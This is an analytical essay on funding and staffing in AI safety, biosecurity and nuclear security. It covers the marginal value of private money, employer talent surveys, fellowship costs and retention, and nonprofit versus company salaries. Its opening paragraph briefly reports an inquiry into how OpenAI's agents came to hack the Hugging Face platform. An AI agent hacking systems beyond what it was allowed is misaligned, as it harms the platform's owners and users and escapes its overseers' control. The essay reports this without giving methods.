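One of these is independent analysis. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Harvard's Belfer Center organised a task force of former senior US officials from both parties to work out how the United States should respond if more countries want nuclear weapons (NTI 2026). Serving officials could do similar work, but they would find it harder to criticise current policy in public. Similarly, Redwood's chief scientist helped to investigate how OpenAI's agents came to hack the AI platform Hugging Face, and an inquiry by OpenAI alone would have been less credible.

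Advocacy can do more than analysis because governments control far more money than foundations. Ruhl recommends it to nuclear donors because governments make every decision about nuclear weapons, so changing how they spend a small part of their budgets may achieve more than any foundation could by itself. But he notes that secrecy prevents outsiders from fully understanding war plans. An advocate may therefore press for a change without knowing whether it would help.

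Private funders can also move early and quickly. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10m for him to start an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. In biosecurity, Founders Pledge argues that most government spending on health security does not target the most extreme pandemics, and that private donors should fund defences that work against any pathogen. One such defence, ultraviolet lighting that disinfects the air in buildings, received little philanthropic money from outside effective altruism, according to the 2024 estimate.

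Private donors can outspend small public bodies. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Will splashy philanthropy cause the biosecurity field to focus on the wrong risks?* compared Coefficient Giving's grantees with the office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons. The office had about $1m a year, while the three largest grantees had received $16m, $12m and $3.5m over two years. The article's concern was that one donor's interest in global catastrophes would crowd out other ways of thinking about biological threats. AI safety seems even more exposed to that problem, since a single foundation expects to commit over $1bn to it this year.

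### Does a small private share mean a high return?

Donors often reason that if private money is only a tiny part of a field's budget, the next private dollar should do a lot of good. This reasoning relies on diminishing returns. People do the best projects first, so a neglected field still has good ones left. Ruhl makes a careful version of this argument. Since nobody can reliably say which nuclear projects work, he uses neglect as a guide, especially where funders seem to avoid a subject for bad reasons.

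Suppose that the benefit of work in a field grows with the logarithm of spending, so that each doubling adds the same amount. If G is government spending and P is private spending on the same kind of work, then:

value of the next dollar = k / (G + P)

Here k stands for how important and how solvable the problem is. Suppose, for illustration, that governments spend $4bn a year on reducing nuclear risk and that philanthropy falls from $47m to $27m. The value of the next dollar rises by only 0.5%, because private money was about 1% of the total. If private donors instead fund work that no government would do, government spending (G) drops out of the formula for that work, and the same fall raises the value of the next dollar by 74%.

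A small private share can therefore mean two opposite things, depending on whether public money does the same job. The share also depends on how the field is defined, although the value of the next dollar does not. Funders gave $40m each year to work on catastrophic biological risks, which was about 4% of biosecurity philanthropy but only 0.03% of the roughly $130bn that the same author estimated for all biosecurity spending. The author guessed, with low confidence, that effective altruist donors provided more than 80% of the $40m.

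The weakest part of the argument is k, because donors may have good reason to leave an area alone. Founders Pledge's *Three simple reasons why we think pro-nuclear climate philanthropy should (at least) triple* includes this caveat in its case for funding nuclear energy, which is a separate subject from nuclear weapons. Nuclear energy receives 0.1 to 0.2% of climate philanthropy, but the organisation says this proves nothing on its own, since an unpromising area might be "correctly underfunded". In nuclear security, private donors may be able to do little where the useful work needs classified information or a government's authority to negotiate.

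The reason for the neglect is therefore more informative than its size. Ruhl applies this to work on what happens after a nuclear weapon is first used, such as keeping a limited war from escalating. Some of the possible reasons he lists for donors avoiding it, such as political discomfort, fear of bad publicity or technical difficulty, would leave good projects unfunded. Others, such as a belief that the work can't succeed or might itself be dangerous, would justify staying away if correct. Ruhl thinks the area is severely neglected, possibly for ideological reasons, but he has no way to measure donors' motives.

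In biosecurity, a reader of the 2024 estimate argued that a field with many funders should miss fewer good projects. The author replied that funders may concentrate on the same few scenarios, such as natural influenza-like outbreaks or engineered, highly lethal ones, and overlook smallpox and drug-resistant infections. On that view, a donor should look for combinations of pathogen and circumstance that nobody covers, even where total spending is large.

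Applications are a more direct test of whether projects are waiting for money. Carnegie Corporation reports that its group's call for nuclear projects drew nearly 500 applications, of which the funders chose 12, for a total of $5.44m. If every applicant had wanted the average winning grant of about $450,000, the requests would have come to roughly $220m, around eight times all nuclear philanthropy in 2021. Many of the rejected projects were probably weak, but the number of applications does not show how many. Open Nuclear Network's *Reclaiming Relevance* argues that more investment in arms control is unlikely unless donors change their priorities or their expectations about impact, or have their concerns addressed. A small budget is a good opportunity if donors are wrong to doubt the work, but if they are right, the rejected applications mostly show that researchers need income.

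## What employers say they cannot find

Employers know which posts they have failed to fill, so asking them is the most direct way to learn whether a field is short of people. 80,000 Hours began asking effective altruism organisations in 2016, and MATS has since interviewed people who hire for AI safety. Both heard repeatedly that experienced staff are hard to find. It is less clear whether more money would help, because neither has asked much about pay.

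### Surveys of effective altruism organisations

In 80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations missing* (2017), twelve employers said how large a donation would have been worth as much to them as their latest hire. The median answer was $307,000, and a few very high figures pulled the average up to $505,000. The question did not specify whether the donation would be made once or every year, which could change the answer threefold for an employee who stayed three years.

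80,000 Hours asked a clearer question in August 2017, mostly at a meeting of the movement's leaders in Oakland, California. The 38 respondents, most of them senior staff at 17 organisations, said how much money they would need to receive to make up for a typical recent hire being unavailable to anyone for three years. *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports the results. 80,000 Hours put almost the same question to 37 people in June 2018, and its *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) reports their answers.

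| Money needed to make up for losing a recent hire for three years | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior hire, median | $1m | $3m |
| Senior hire, mean | $8.2m | $7.4m |
| Senior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $0.5m to $19m | $0.4m to $20m |
| Junior hire, median | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Junior hire, mean | $1.3m | $1.05m |
| Junior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $30,000 to $1m | $60,000 to $3.2m |

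The medians rose sharply while the means fell. With only about 25 answers to each question, neither change is good evidence that staff became more or less valuable. 80,000 Hours warned readers against relying on the figures, partly because people had answered quickly and some had probably seen the previous year's results. In 2017 many respondents had inverted their answers to one of the harder questions, for example writing a fifth when they meant five.

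Respondents also rated, from 0 to 4, how much a lack of talent and a lack of funding held their organisations back. Talent scored 2.5 in 2017 and 2.8 in 2018, compared with 1.2 and 1.5 for funding. Eighteen respondents in 2017 estimated how much more good they would do over three years with twice the money or twice the pool of applicants, adjusted for quality. The averages, weighted by organisation size, were 28% for money and 49% for applicants.

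That comparison seems to favour more good applicants over more money, but nobody estimated what it would cost to double the number of good applicants. Doubling a $2m budget costs $2m a year. If a $500,000 recruitment campaign could double the number of good applicants, a donor should pay for the campaign, but if it took $10m of training, the donor might do better to give the organisation the $2m.

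The 2018 survey also asked how soon two recruits would have to arrive to be worth as much as one recruit today. The median answer was two years, which implies that employers discounted future recruits by 41% a year. They discounted future donations by only 16%, so they seem to have wanted people more urgently than money. However, some respondents had no use for a second person with the same skills, which would raise the 41% figure.

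Demand for some skills changed quickly. Respondents chose the skills that their own organisation and the whole movement would need most over the next five years. Votes for operations (running an organisation's finances, hiring and offices) rose from 23 in 2017 to 41 in 2018. Web developers were in demand in 2016 but ranked near the bottom a year later. Common skills like these can go from scarce to plentiful within a year or two, but the ability to lead a research team is much less likely to.

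In 2018, 23 respondents said the movement as a whole needed government and policy experts, but only seven said their own organisations did. 80,000 Hours could not tell whether respondents wanted these experts in government, in existing think tanks or in organisations that did not yet exist. Only some respondents worked on AI safety, while others ran charity evaluators, animal welfare groups or organisations that promote effective altruism.

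### Can an employer that rejects most applicants be short of people?

Readers soon asked why the surveyed organisations did not hire more junior employees if each was worth $450,000. By 80,000 Hours' estimate, the organisations had together hired only 30 to 50 people in the past year, and they were turning away applicants who looked qualified.

80,000 Hours replied in October 2018 with *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on*, a post on the EA Forum. Its survey had asked about people whom the organisations had already found, trained and learned to trust. Recruiting the next person would take senior staff's time, and the recruit might not work out. A group with fewer than 30 staff can absorb only a few newcomers a year, so it may care a great deal about whom it hires and still reject many good applicants. An organisation that has no use for extra donations will also name a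 very large sum, because extra money is worth little to it.

The survey's own medians show how this could happen. An organisation that values a senior employee at $3m over three years values a tenth of that person's time at $300,000. If supervising a junior takes that tenth, a junior who is certain to succeed adds $450,000 and costs $300,000 in supervision. With a two in three chance of success, the expected gain is also $300,000, and hiring the junior achieves nothing on balance. (This assumes that respondents had not already subtracted the cost of supervision, which the question did not ask them to do.)

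Some readers accepted the explanation but objected to the term "talent constraint". One wrote that it implied a lack of good applicants, when these organisations were limited by their capacity to use people. Another wrote that for senior roles, such as running a research group, organisations would take almost anyone who met the standard, but very few did. For junior roles, good applicants outnumbered the places, because one manager cannot supervise dozens of people. This reader worried that a 23-year-old management consultant might hear that the movement is desperate for people, give up a promising career and spend years applying without success.

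Employers who are short of supervisors will reject many able juniors, which answers most of the original objection. This explanation would be wrong if employers were also rejecting many applicants who could supervise from the start. None of the surveys counted rejections by seniority, so the explanation is untested.

One reader pointed out that a donor, unlike a new employee, needs no training or supervision, so anything that makes hiring burdensome is also a reason to earn money and donate it. The survey's author answered that if the donation pays for new staff, the organisation still has to train and supervise them. The reader replied that donations could instead raise salaries, pay for advertising or go to other organisations, none of which requires many new recruits. An organisation short of supervisors therefore benefits most from a donation that pays for something other than more junior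 staff.

### Technical teams in 2024 and late 2025

MATS began its first study to check the common claim that AI safety is limited mainly by a lack of research leadership. In the winter and spring of 2024, its staff interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders, for 30 minutes to two hours each. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (Kidd et al., 2024) found the claim only partly true. It applied mainly to medium-sized organisations, and even there the ability to manage people often mattered more than research insight.

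The study sorted researchers into three types. "Iterators" design and run experiments quickly, "connectors" link theory to experiments and start new lines of research, and "amplifiers" manage people and projects. Safety teams at AI companies, organisations with fewer than ten staff and funders of independent researchers most wanted iterators. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted amplifiers. A co-author later said that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 iterators, ten amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors.

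Whether money was the main constraint also depended on an organisation's size. Kidd and colleagues reported that the smallest organisations were generally short of funding, while those approaching 20 staff strongly needed managers. A team of six might therefore hire soon after receiving a grant, while a team of 20 might first have to find a manager. Funders of independent researchers said they already had plenty of talented applicants, but wanted more proposals on established research directions and fewer speculative new ones.

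One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Most small AI safety organisations grew around one connector's idea, so they have little use for a second, but the field might benefit from another founder. The authors agreed that they had said little about founding new organisations. They had also left out policy organisations because they had interviewed too few of them. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how AI models work internally, said managers were more important to that team than the study implied.

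MATS repeated the exercise in late 2025 with 23 interviews, which pointed to a shortage of senior researchers and, as a result, very selective hiring. Interviewees said that even where funding was available, each senior researcher could mentor only a few people before the quality of the mentoring fell. Employers put more trust in a recommendation from a known colleague who had worked with the candidate than in degrees, interviews or even publications.

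Employers may overlook capable people whom nobody in the field has worked with, which would make the shortage look worse than it is. They disagreed about how to identify such people. Some thought a three-month fellowship was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, to screen four or five times as many candidates. Part of the difficulty in hiring seems to be a lack of reliable information about candidates.

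Besides money and people, two other things limited hiring, and donors can do little about either. Some larger organisations had room to grow, but internal rules on headcount prevented them from hiring. AI companies mostly gave the jobs of building safety measures into their products to their own engineers, who already knew the company's systems.

Interviewees thought that AI tools were making experience more valuable. Senior engineers notice when code written by an AI system is badly designed and tell the system how to fix it. Juniors often accept the code, and someone has to rewrite it later. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical tasks and more people who can choose research directions and direct AI systems. If they are right, employers will have less reason to hire the juniors who would otherwise become seniors, and a shortage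 of supervisors could become self-perpetuating.

This evidence is thin. MATS described its report as a synthesis of impressions, and it did not measure anyone's work. The interviewees were also describing tools that are now about a year old. Their forecasts may not hold either. In 2024 few organisations wanted connectors, but by late 2025 most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, MATS said it had not formally checked. The report's author had the impression that the three types still applied but that demand was shifting between them. A training programme that takes several years to produce a researcher cannot follow such changes closely.

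MATS also has an interest in the results, since it trains researchers and asks for donations at the end of the report. Its finding that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring serves that interest. The main conclusion is somewhat more credible because it is less convenient for an organisation that mostly trains juniors.

### Policy, operations and leadership

There is less survey evidence about the other roles. For its *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, the research organisation Rethink Priorities questioned 25 people who attended a meeting of organisations that support effective altruism. It sent a shorter version to other organisations, but only seven people replied. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that the survey's respondents expected leadership and strategy skills to be the most valuable to recruit across effective altruism, and that it is unclear how far this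 applies to AI safety.

The same 2026 review is the broadest attempt to distinguish between AI safety roles. It draws on what organisations had published, interviews with five senior operations professionals and conversations with others in the field. The strength of the evidence varies a lot between roles.

| Role | What employers seem to lack | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Seniors and research managers, and information security specialists | MATS interviews, a 2023 survey, job advertisements |
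| Policy | People who combine technical and political knowledge, and experienced political operators | One 2023 post and unpublished data |
| Operations and fieldbuilding | Senior staff who also know the field | Interviews, unpublished data and posts by practitioners |
| Grantmaking | Grantmakers, though sources disagree about how much experience they need | Posts by current and former grantmakers |
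| Leadership | Possibly leaders and founders | Anecdotes |

Some policy shortages would be hard to fix with money. A job may require living in Washington or Brussels, holding a particular citizenship or getting a security clearance. Several policy fellowships received plenty of applications and still accepted fewer people than they had room for. This could mean that few applicants were suitable, or that the selectors were too strict. The review also warns that even the best methods of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well, so some of the rejected applicants could probably have done the work.

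Many operations openings attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Organisations want experienced people who are committed to the mission, but most candidates are either junior and committed or senior with little interest in AI safety. The shortage therefore depends partly on what employers insist on. Organisations can hire accountants from outside the field, but they usually want programme managers who already know it.

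The review claimed that almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders existed outside AI safety. A reader disagreed, citing the environmental, labour and civil rights movements, which have decades of practice and tens of thousands of organisers. The author replied that such people exist but are hard to find, because they share no professional community and their job titles rarely mention fieldbuilding. This shortage is much milder than the one the review first described, and money for recruiters might ease it.

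There is no published information on the hiring needs of policy organisations or of foundations other than Coefficient Giving, on the number of people working on AI safety in 2026, or on whether the programmes that help founders start organisations have enough good candidates. There is also no good published forecast of how AI models' growing skill at hacking will change the need for security staff.

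The author had been in the field for only four months and acknowledged relying heavily on publications by MATS and grantmakers at Coefficient Giving. The review takes much of its case from the MATS studies, so its agreement with them is weaker confirmation than it looks. But it cites separate research by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, that also found a need for senior researchers.

### What employers would pay, and which employers nobody asked

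If an employer can't fill a post at $100,000, it might fill it at $200,000. In a rare attempt to ask about this, 80,000 Hours asked some respondents to its 2017 survey what they would do if they spent more on attracting talent, and whether they would raise salaries. It published 16 answers. One respondent said that qualified people "just don't really exist", while another would raise salaries and recruit harder, because many good candidates had probably never heard of the jobs. Five said that offering newcomers more would mean raises for existing staff or cause resentment among them, as in the economic model where everyone gets the same pay.

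One employer guessed that salaries 50% higher would increase hiring by about 10%. If an organisation with ten people on $100,000 each raised everyone to $150,000 and gained one more person, its pay bill would rise from $1m to $1.65m, so the eleventh person would in effect cost $650,000 a year. The median estimate of a senior hire's value was about $330,000 a year in the 2017 survey and $1m in the 2018 survey, so the raise looks worthwhile only on the 2018 figure. The employer also expected existing staff to become 5 to 10% more productive and more likely to stay, which strengthens the case for the raise on either figure.

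Neither MATS study reports what employers had offered for the posts they could not fill, so readers cannot tell whether a better offer would have filled them. The survey questions were also mainly about the value of the last hire, but the case for a talent constraint depends on the value of the next one.

There is even less evidence about biosecurity and nuclear security. In 2018, 80,000 Hours asked 18 effective altruism leaders how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add someone to the community who could get a policy research job at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, working on global catastrophic biological risks. The median answer was $950,000, compared with $2.5m for someone who could get a technical AI safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The leaders were valuing a job at somebody else's organisation, so their answers are better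 evidence of how they ranked the two causes than of whether the centre had trouble hiring. The number who thought the movement needed more life scientists fell from nine in 2017 to three in 2018. Neither survey listed nuclear expertise among the skills respondents could choose.

These answers don't show whether biosecurity laboratories and arms control think tanks turn away juniors for lack of supervisors or lack of money. The two problems would need opposite responses from a donor. The nearly 500 applications to Carnegie Corporation's call for nuclear projects suggest that many people in that field want funding, but only employers could say whether they would struggle to find staff if they received it.

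## Training programmes, mentors and who stays in the field

Employers in AI safety want people who can work with little supervision, and research fellowships try to train them. A fellowship pays someone to spend a few months on a research project under an experienced mentor, and the fellow then looks for a job. It adds a worker to the field only if the fellow stays and would not have joined anyway. Programmes publish much more about how many fellows stay than about how many would have joined anyway.

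### How a fellowship works

MATS, the largest research fellowship in AI safety, ran for up to 12 weeks in summer 2026, mostly in Berkeley, and planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Applicants first fill in a general form, which MATS advises them to set aside a few hours for. Those who do well may then take a coding test of three to five hours. They also apply to "streams", research groups led by one or more mentors, and the mentors rank the applicants they want.

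MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an internal evaluation, follows the 2,203 people who applied for that summer. An AI model screened out about 10% of them. AI-graded scores then made the largest cut, from 1,991 to 804, before mentors had reviewed any applications. Mentors ranked 189 of the 804, and 126 people, or 5.7% of all applicants, received offers.

Fellows choose a project in the first weeks. In the largest stream, dozens of researchers from AI companies and nonprofits pitch ideas, and fellows try some out for about a week before stating their preferences. Fellows then meet a mentor for at least an hour a week. Research managers employed by MATS also meet most fellows weekly to help when a project gets stuck. Fellows write a research plan midway and present their results at the end. Some then apply for six to 12 months of further funding, and MATS has recently accepted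 about 80% of those who did. Those who don't continue look for jobs or return to their studies.

### More fellows than the field has staff

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, about twice McAleese's 2025 count of everyone working in the field. If three quarters of them found AI safety jobs, the field would more than double in a year. That is hard to believe when supervisors are scarce, so either many fellows will leave or the total counts some people more than once. Some double counting is certain, because newcomers often take one or two part-time programmes before a full-time one like MATS. Each programme can then report the same person's job as a placement, so adding up placements overstates how many people the field has gained.

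Acceptance rates can mislead for a similar reason. Pivotal, another research fellowship, accepts about 3% of its applicants and says similar programmes accept 1 to 5%. If 1,000 people each applied to ten programmes with 30 places apiece, every programme would accept 3%, but 300 people would get a place somewhere, assuming nobody took two.

Training programmes have far fewer places for people who don't want to do research. About seven programmes train programme managers, fieldbuilders, founders and similar staff. They have some 300 places in 2026, or one for every seven or eight research places. The number of policy places is in between. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts 15 to 20 policy and governance fellowships and guesses that several hundred people finish them each year.

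Many fellowships leave places empty despite the number of applicants, partly because some admit only people who meet a fixed standard. An organiser at ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, explained this in the discussion of *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an audit of 17 training programmes. If 15 of 100 applicants meet the standard, the bootcamp runs with 15 people, even if it has room for 25. The organiser expects the best three participants to achieve more than the other 12 combined. On that view, filling the ten empty places would add little.

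However, a fixed standard works only if selectors can tell who meets it. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who revisited his early ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The average rating had hardly changed, but individual ratings had typically moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale. He had first rated the two strongest performers "somewhat above average" and "below average". Reviewers at programmes with thousands of applicants also have little time for each one. Programmes could lose fewer good people by referring their best rejected applicants to one another, which would cost much less than starting another fellowship.

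### Mentors

In winter 2023–24, MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors, or just over three fellows per mentor. In summer 2026 the ratio was 1.2. Part of the fall may come from how mentors are counted, since several can now share a project. If each mentor trained only 1.2 people over a three-year training period, the ceiling in the growth model would drop from 36% a year to about 17%. But a fellowship lasts only a few months, and a mentor can take new fellows in later cohorts. Neel Nanda, who studies how AI models work internally, has supervised about 60 MATS fellows.

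MATS does not pay its mentors. In a reply to Thomas-Walters, its co-executive director Ryan Kidd called mentors, not fellows, the programme's main client, and said that the best mentors will work only with the strongest applicants. He added that "strong mentors seem to be much rarer than strong fellows". Donors therefore can't get more strong mentors just by paying for them.

Good mentors are in short supply, although many more people offer to mentor than MATS accepts. It took every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. MATS (2024), a survey of people from its first four programmes, gives some support to this selectivity, because the mentors they found less useful generally had little time for them or little mentoring experience. However, 82% of respondents called their peers a significant part of the programme's value, compared with 72% for mentorship. Some of the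 benefit thus comes from putting able people in the same building, which is much easier to fund than good mentorship.

Besides its fellows, MATS now takes up to 30 people a year for a residency. At the planning stage, Kidd described it as lasting one to two years and meant for senior researchers. If all 30 became supervisors, they would probably relieve the shortage of mentors more than 30 extra fellows would.

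### How many fellows stay

MATS previously reported that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety. It now says that 75% of those from before 2026 work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". Unless older alumni have left the field, the rate for those who finished in 2025 must be below 75%, perhaps only because they have had less time to find work.

The 2024 survey of MATS alumni had 72 replies, from 46% of those surveyed. Of those who replied, 78% were doing alignment research, including 29% who were working independently. The true share would be 36% if none of the non-respondents were doing alignment research and 90% if all of them were. MATS was also tracing alumni through public information, which may make its later figures more reliable. Its 2025 survey had 123 replies, and in its internal analysis MATS treats the results as an upper bound because engaged and successful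 alumni are more likely to reply.

Other programmes publish less. Thomas-Walters found that LASR Labs gives its 90% figure only in recruitment posts, and that the Talos Fellowship gives its 70% figure (58 of 83 alumni) only in an appeal for donations. BlueDot reports that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months but does not define the term. Only two of the 17 programmes published the response rate for the survey behind their claims. None had compared its participants with similar people who did not take part, although funders have put at least $70m into such programmes. After the audit appeared, ML4Good published its own assessment, which includes a response rate and a full cost per outcome but no comparison group.

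An employer that runs a fellowship can hire the fellows when it ends. According to an unofficial copy of an announcement by Anthropic, more than 40% of the first fellows in its programme joined the company full-time. The fellowship works as a long job trial for the company. The figure shows little about whether other organisations could have hired the same people.

### Who would have come anyway

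Some self-selection is almost certain. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have joined MATS without a stipend, and people that committed may well have entered the field another way. Selection also favours applicants who already think like members of the field. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* looked at scores for applicants' theory of change, their account of how their work would reduce risk. Mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants with scores in the top fifth and 3.8% of those with scores in the bottom fifth.

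Fellows' answers about what they would have done instead of MATS suggest that the programme has a large effect. In winter 2023–24, 24% said they might have done alignment research without a mentor and 13% with one, while 21% might have worked at a technology company on something else and 13% might have taken classes. Fellows could give more than one answer, so at most 37% thought they might have done alignment research that winter. But the question covered only that winter, and someone who spent it taking classes could still have joined the field a year later.

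Alumni also credit MATS with benefits that help a person win a job without enlarging the field. In the 2025 survey, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A stronger CV may get one candidate hired in place of another, but it still has some value, because a programme that has already tested candidates saves employers some of the work of finding them.

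Thomas-Walters proposes a better test, comparing applicants just above the admission cutoff with those just below it. Programmes already hold the application scores, and LinkedIn would show where most applicants work 18 months later. Kidd objected to a different proposal, that MATS admit some applicants at random. He argued that mentors would refuse fellows they had not chosen, that results would take six to 18 months, and that little time remains before very advanced AI arrives. Thomas-Walters answered that her design uses past applicants and would not change any cohort.

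MATS's summer 2026 intake had 126 offers and 63 people on the waiting list. Comparing two groups of that size could reliably detect a gap of about 20 percentage points, such as 75% against 55% working in the field, but would probably miss a gap of ten. Programmes would have to pool their records to detect smaller gaps. Rejected applicants often reapply or join another fellowship, so the comparison would understate the combined effect of fellowships.

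The ML4Good organiser also objected that the method measures the effect on borderline applicants, while most of the value may come from the best few. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help. That seems right for someone who would have got the same job anyway, but less so for a founder. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says Apollo almost certainly would not exist without MATS. Each new organisation also creates jobs for others.

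### What an additional worker costs

When MATS was raising money for its 2026 programmes, Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800, which is probably out of date. MATS advertised a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing for summer 2026, but fellows starting in January 2027 will get a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 for computing. If Kidd's figure included the summer amounts and other costs have not changed, an additional fellow now costs about $57,000.

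The cost per additional worker is the cost per fellow divided by the share of fellows whom the programme adds to the field. On a favourable assumption, that share is 38%, which is the 75% who stay minus the 37% who might have done alignment research anyway.

AI Safety Camp, a short and much cheaper programme for newcomers to the field, is the best available guide for a pessimistic assumption. Holton and Yagudin estimated in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* that 5 to 10% of its participants became AI safety researchers who otherwise would not have joined the field. The camp commissioned the assessment, and Yagudin is one of its alumni. MATS fellows are more likely to stay in the field, but also more likely to have joined without help, so 10% is a reasonable low estimate for MATS.

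| Share of fellows added to the field | Cost per additional worker at $40,800 a fellow | At $57,000 a fellow |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | $107,000 | $150,000 |
| 10% | $408,000 | $570,000 |

These figures leave out mentors' time, which may be the most expensive input. They also hold only if every additional worker takes a post that would otherwise have stayed empty or gone to somebody worse. If half of them took jobs that equally good candidates would have filled, the cost per additional worker, at $57,000 a fellow, would rise to $300,000 or $1.14m. Thomas-Walters found that no programme had published evidence on this. Displacement seems likely among junior researchers, who compete for few posts.

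By the same measure, AI Safety Camp looks like much better value, at $12,000 to $30,000 per additional researcher. But that figure would not include the cost of the further training that some participants probably needed before anyone employed them.

Kidd says that MATS mainly aims to get people into the field sooner, not to recruit people who would never have joined. If that were its only effect, and each fellow who stayed started work six months earlier, spending $5.7m on 100 fellows would buy 37.5 extra years of work at about $152,000 a year, before salaries. That is a reasonable price if work done now is worth much more than work done later, as people who expect very advanced AI within a few years believe.

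### Whether jobs follow in the other two fields

Training adds workers to biosecurity or nuclear security only if someone can employ them afterwards. MATS opened a biosecurity track in autumn 2026, but it focuses on catastrophic biological risk from AI. Biosecurity fellows in general can look for jobs in a large public sector.

Nuclear policy has much less private money for salaries. Suppose a foundation trained 20 nuclear policy fellows a year and 15 of them stayed, each on $100,000 at a private organisation. After five years, the 75 who stayed would cost $7.5m a year in salaries, more than a quarter of all nuclear philanthropy in 2021. That is less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit to AI work in 2026. A nuclear fellowship therefore needs to lead to government jobs, where the retirement of older specialists may open posts, or have a funder willing to pay for the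 jobs as well as the training.

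## Salaries, job moves and career advice

Fellows who finish a training programme choose among companies, nonprofits and government institutes, which pay very different amounts. If a nonprofit cannot fill a post because a company pays more, a donor might solve the problem by funding a higher salary. In AI safety, donors can afford to match companies' advertised salaries, but the shares companies offer on top are much more expensive to match.

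### What AI safety researchers earn

In March 2026 Anthropic was offering $350,000 to $500,000 a year, plus shares in the company, for research on how to keep powerful AI systems under control, according to its San Francisco job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. The average range across 19 of the company's safety advertisements is somewhat lower, at $313,000 to $421,000, according to Inference Jobs' *Anthropic AI Safety Salaries*.

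The best-paying nonprofits offer salaries close to Anthropic's. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests whether advanced AI models could be dangerous, listed $285,548 to $503,116 for researchers and engineers that same month. The midpoint of that range is about $394,000, 7% below the midpoint of Anthropic's. METR (2026) added that it might pay exceptional researchers much more. METR's *Careers* page promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", but a nonprofit has no shares to give on top of that.

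Government and academic institutes pay far less, as London salaries show. Anthropic advertised its alignment job there at £260,000 to £370,000, almost the same as its San Francisco range once converted to dollars. UK AISI's *Research Scientist* advertisement offered £85,000 to £95,000 for one of its middle grades, but only £42,495 of that was base salary, and the rest was a "technical talent allowance". Without the allowance, the pay would be slightly below the £45,505 to £51,241 that the Alan Turing Institute (2026), Britain's national centre for data science and AI, advertised for a fixed-term job in defence and national security.

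| Employer and post | Advertised salary | In dollars, at $1.36 to the pound |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment researcher, San Francisco | $350,000–$500,000 | same |
| METR, researcher or engineer, Berkeley | $285,548–$503,116 | same |
| Anthropic, alignment researcher, London | £260,000–£370,000 | $354,000–$503,000 |
| UK AISI, research scientist, level 4, London | £85,000–£95,000 | $116,000–$129,000 |
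| The Alan Turing Institute, fixed-term post, London | £45,505–£51,241 | $62,000–$70,000 |

The posts don't match exactly in seniority, so the table exaggerates some gaps. Most of UK AISI's offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, and a scientist at the top of that range would earn 79% more at the bottom of Anthropic's. Few could make the move, though. Anthropic told London applicants that it was hiring there "opportunistically" and might not reply unless it saw an unusually strong fit. With so few jobs available, very high salaries draw away only a few people, although they may be the ones an institute most needs to keep.

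Company pay also seems to have risen quickly. In January 2026 Anthropic had listed the San Francisco job at $315,000 to $340,000, so the top of the range rose by 47% in about two months. The bottom rose by only 11%, and the range may have widened because the company began advertising junior and senior posts together. The London range, previously £250,000 to £270,000, changed in the same way. If much of the increase was in pay for the same work, a nonprofit with a budget fixed by a two-year grant would have trouble keeping up.

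### Whether donors could match company pay

Many AI safety nonprofits have paid much less than METR. US nonprofits must disclose the pay of their leaders and best-paid staff on public tax forms. *Ryan Kidd's quick takes* compiles these figures for AI safety and effective altruism organisations from 2019 to 2023, as part of a review of MATS's own salaries. The most common pay level in 2023 was about $178,000. The forms leave out many people who earned under $100,000, and probably many junior staff at larger organisations, so typical pay was lower. Salaries may have risen in the three years since.

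Raising 100 people from $178,000 to the bottom of METR's range would cost about $10.8m a year, roughly 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI work in 2026. Donors could therefore close most of the gap in base salaries. Kidd also found that organisations of similar size, such as Redwood and FAR AI, paid different amounts for equivalent jobs, and he suspected that differences in funding were the main reason. If he is right, some nonprofits are losing candidates because they lack money, even though the field as a whole is well funded.

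Shares are much harder to match. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* puts the pay of most researchers at leading AI companies at around $1m a year, and that of a few stars at over $30m. These are rough estimates based on a salary-sharing website and news reports. To match the $1m, METR would have to add about $600,000 to the middle of its salary range. For a group of 100 researchers, that would come to $60m a year, mostly for people who already work there. If the raise attracted 20 more researchers, the wage bill would grow from $39m to $120m, an increase of about $4m for each additional researcher.

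No foundation could sensibly compete for the highest-paid researchers, because one researcher on $30m would cost more than all nuclear philanthropy in 2021. But a nonprofit doesn't need to match the full pay package, since some people will take less money for independence or for work they think matters more. Job advertisements don't show how many would. Finding out would require asking candidates who turned down nonprofit offers where they went and what they were paid.

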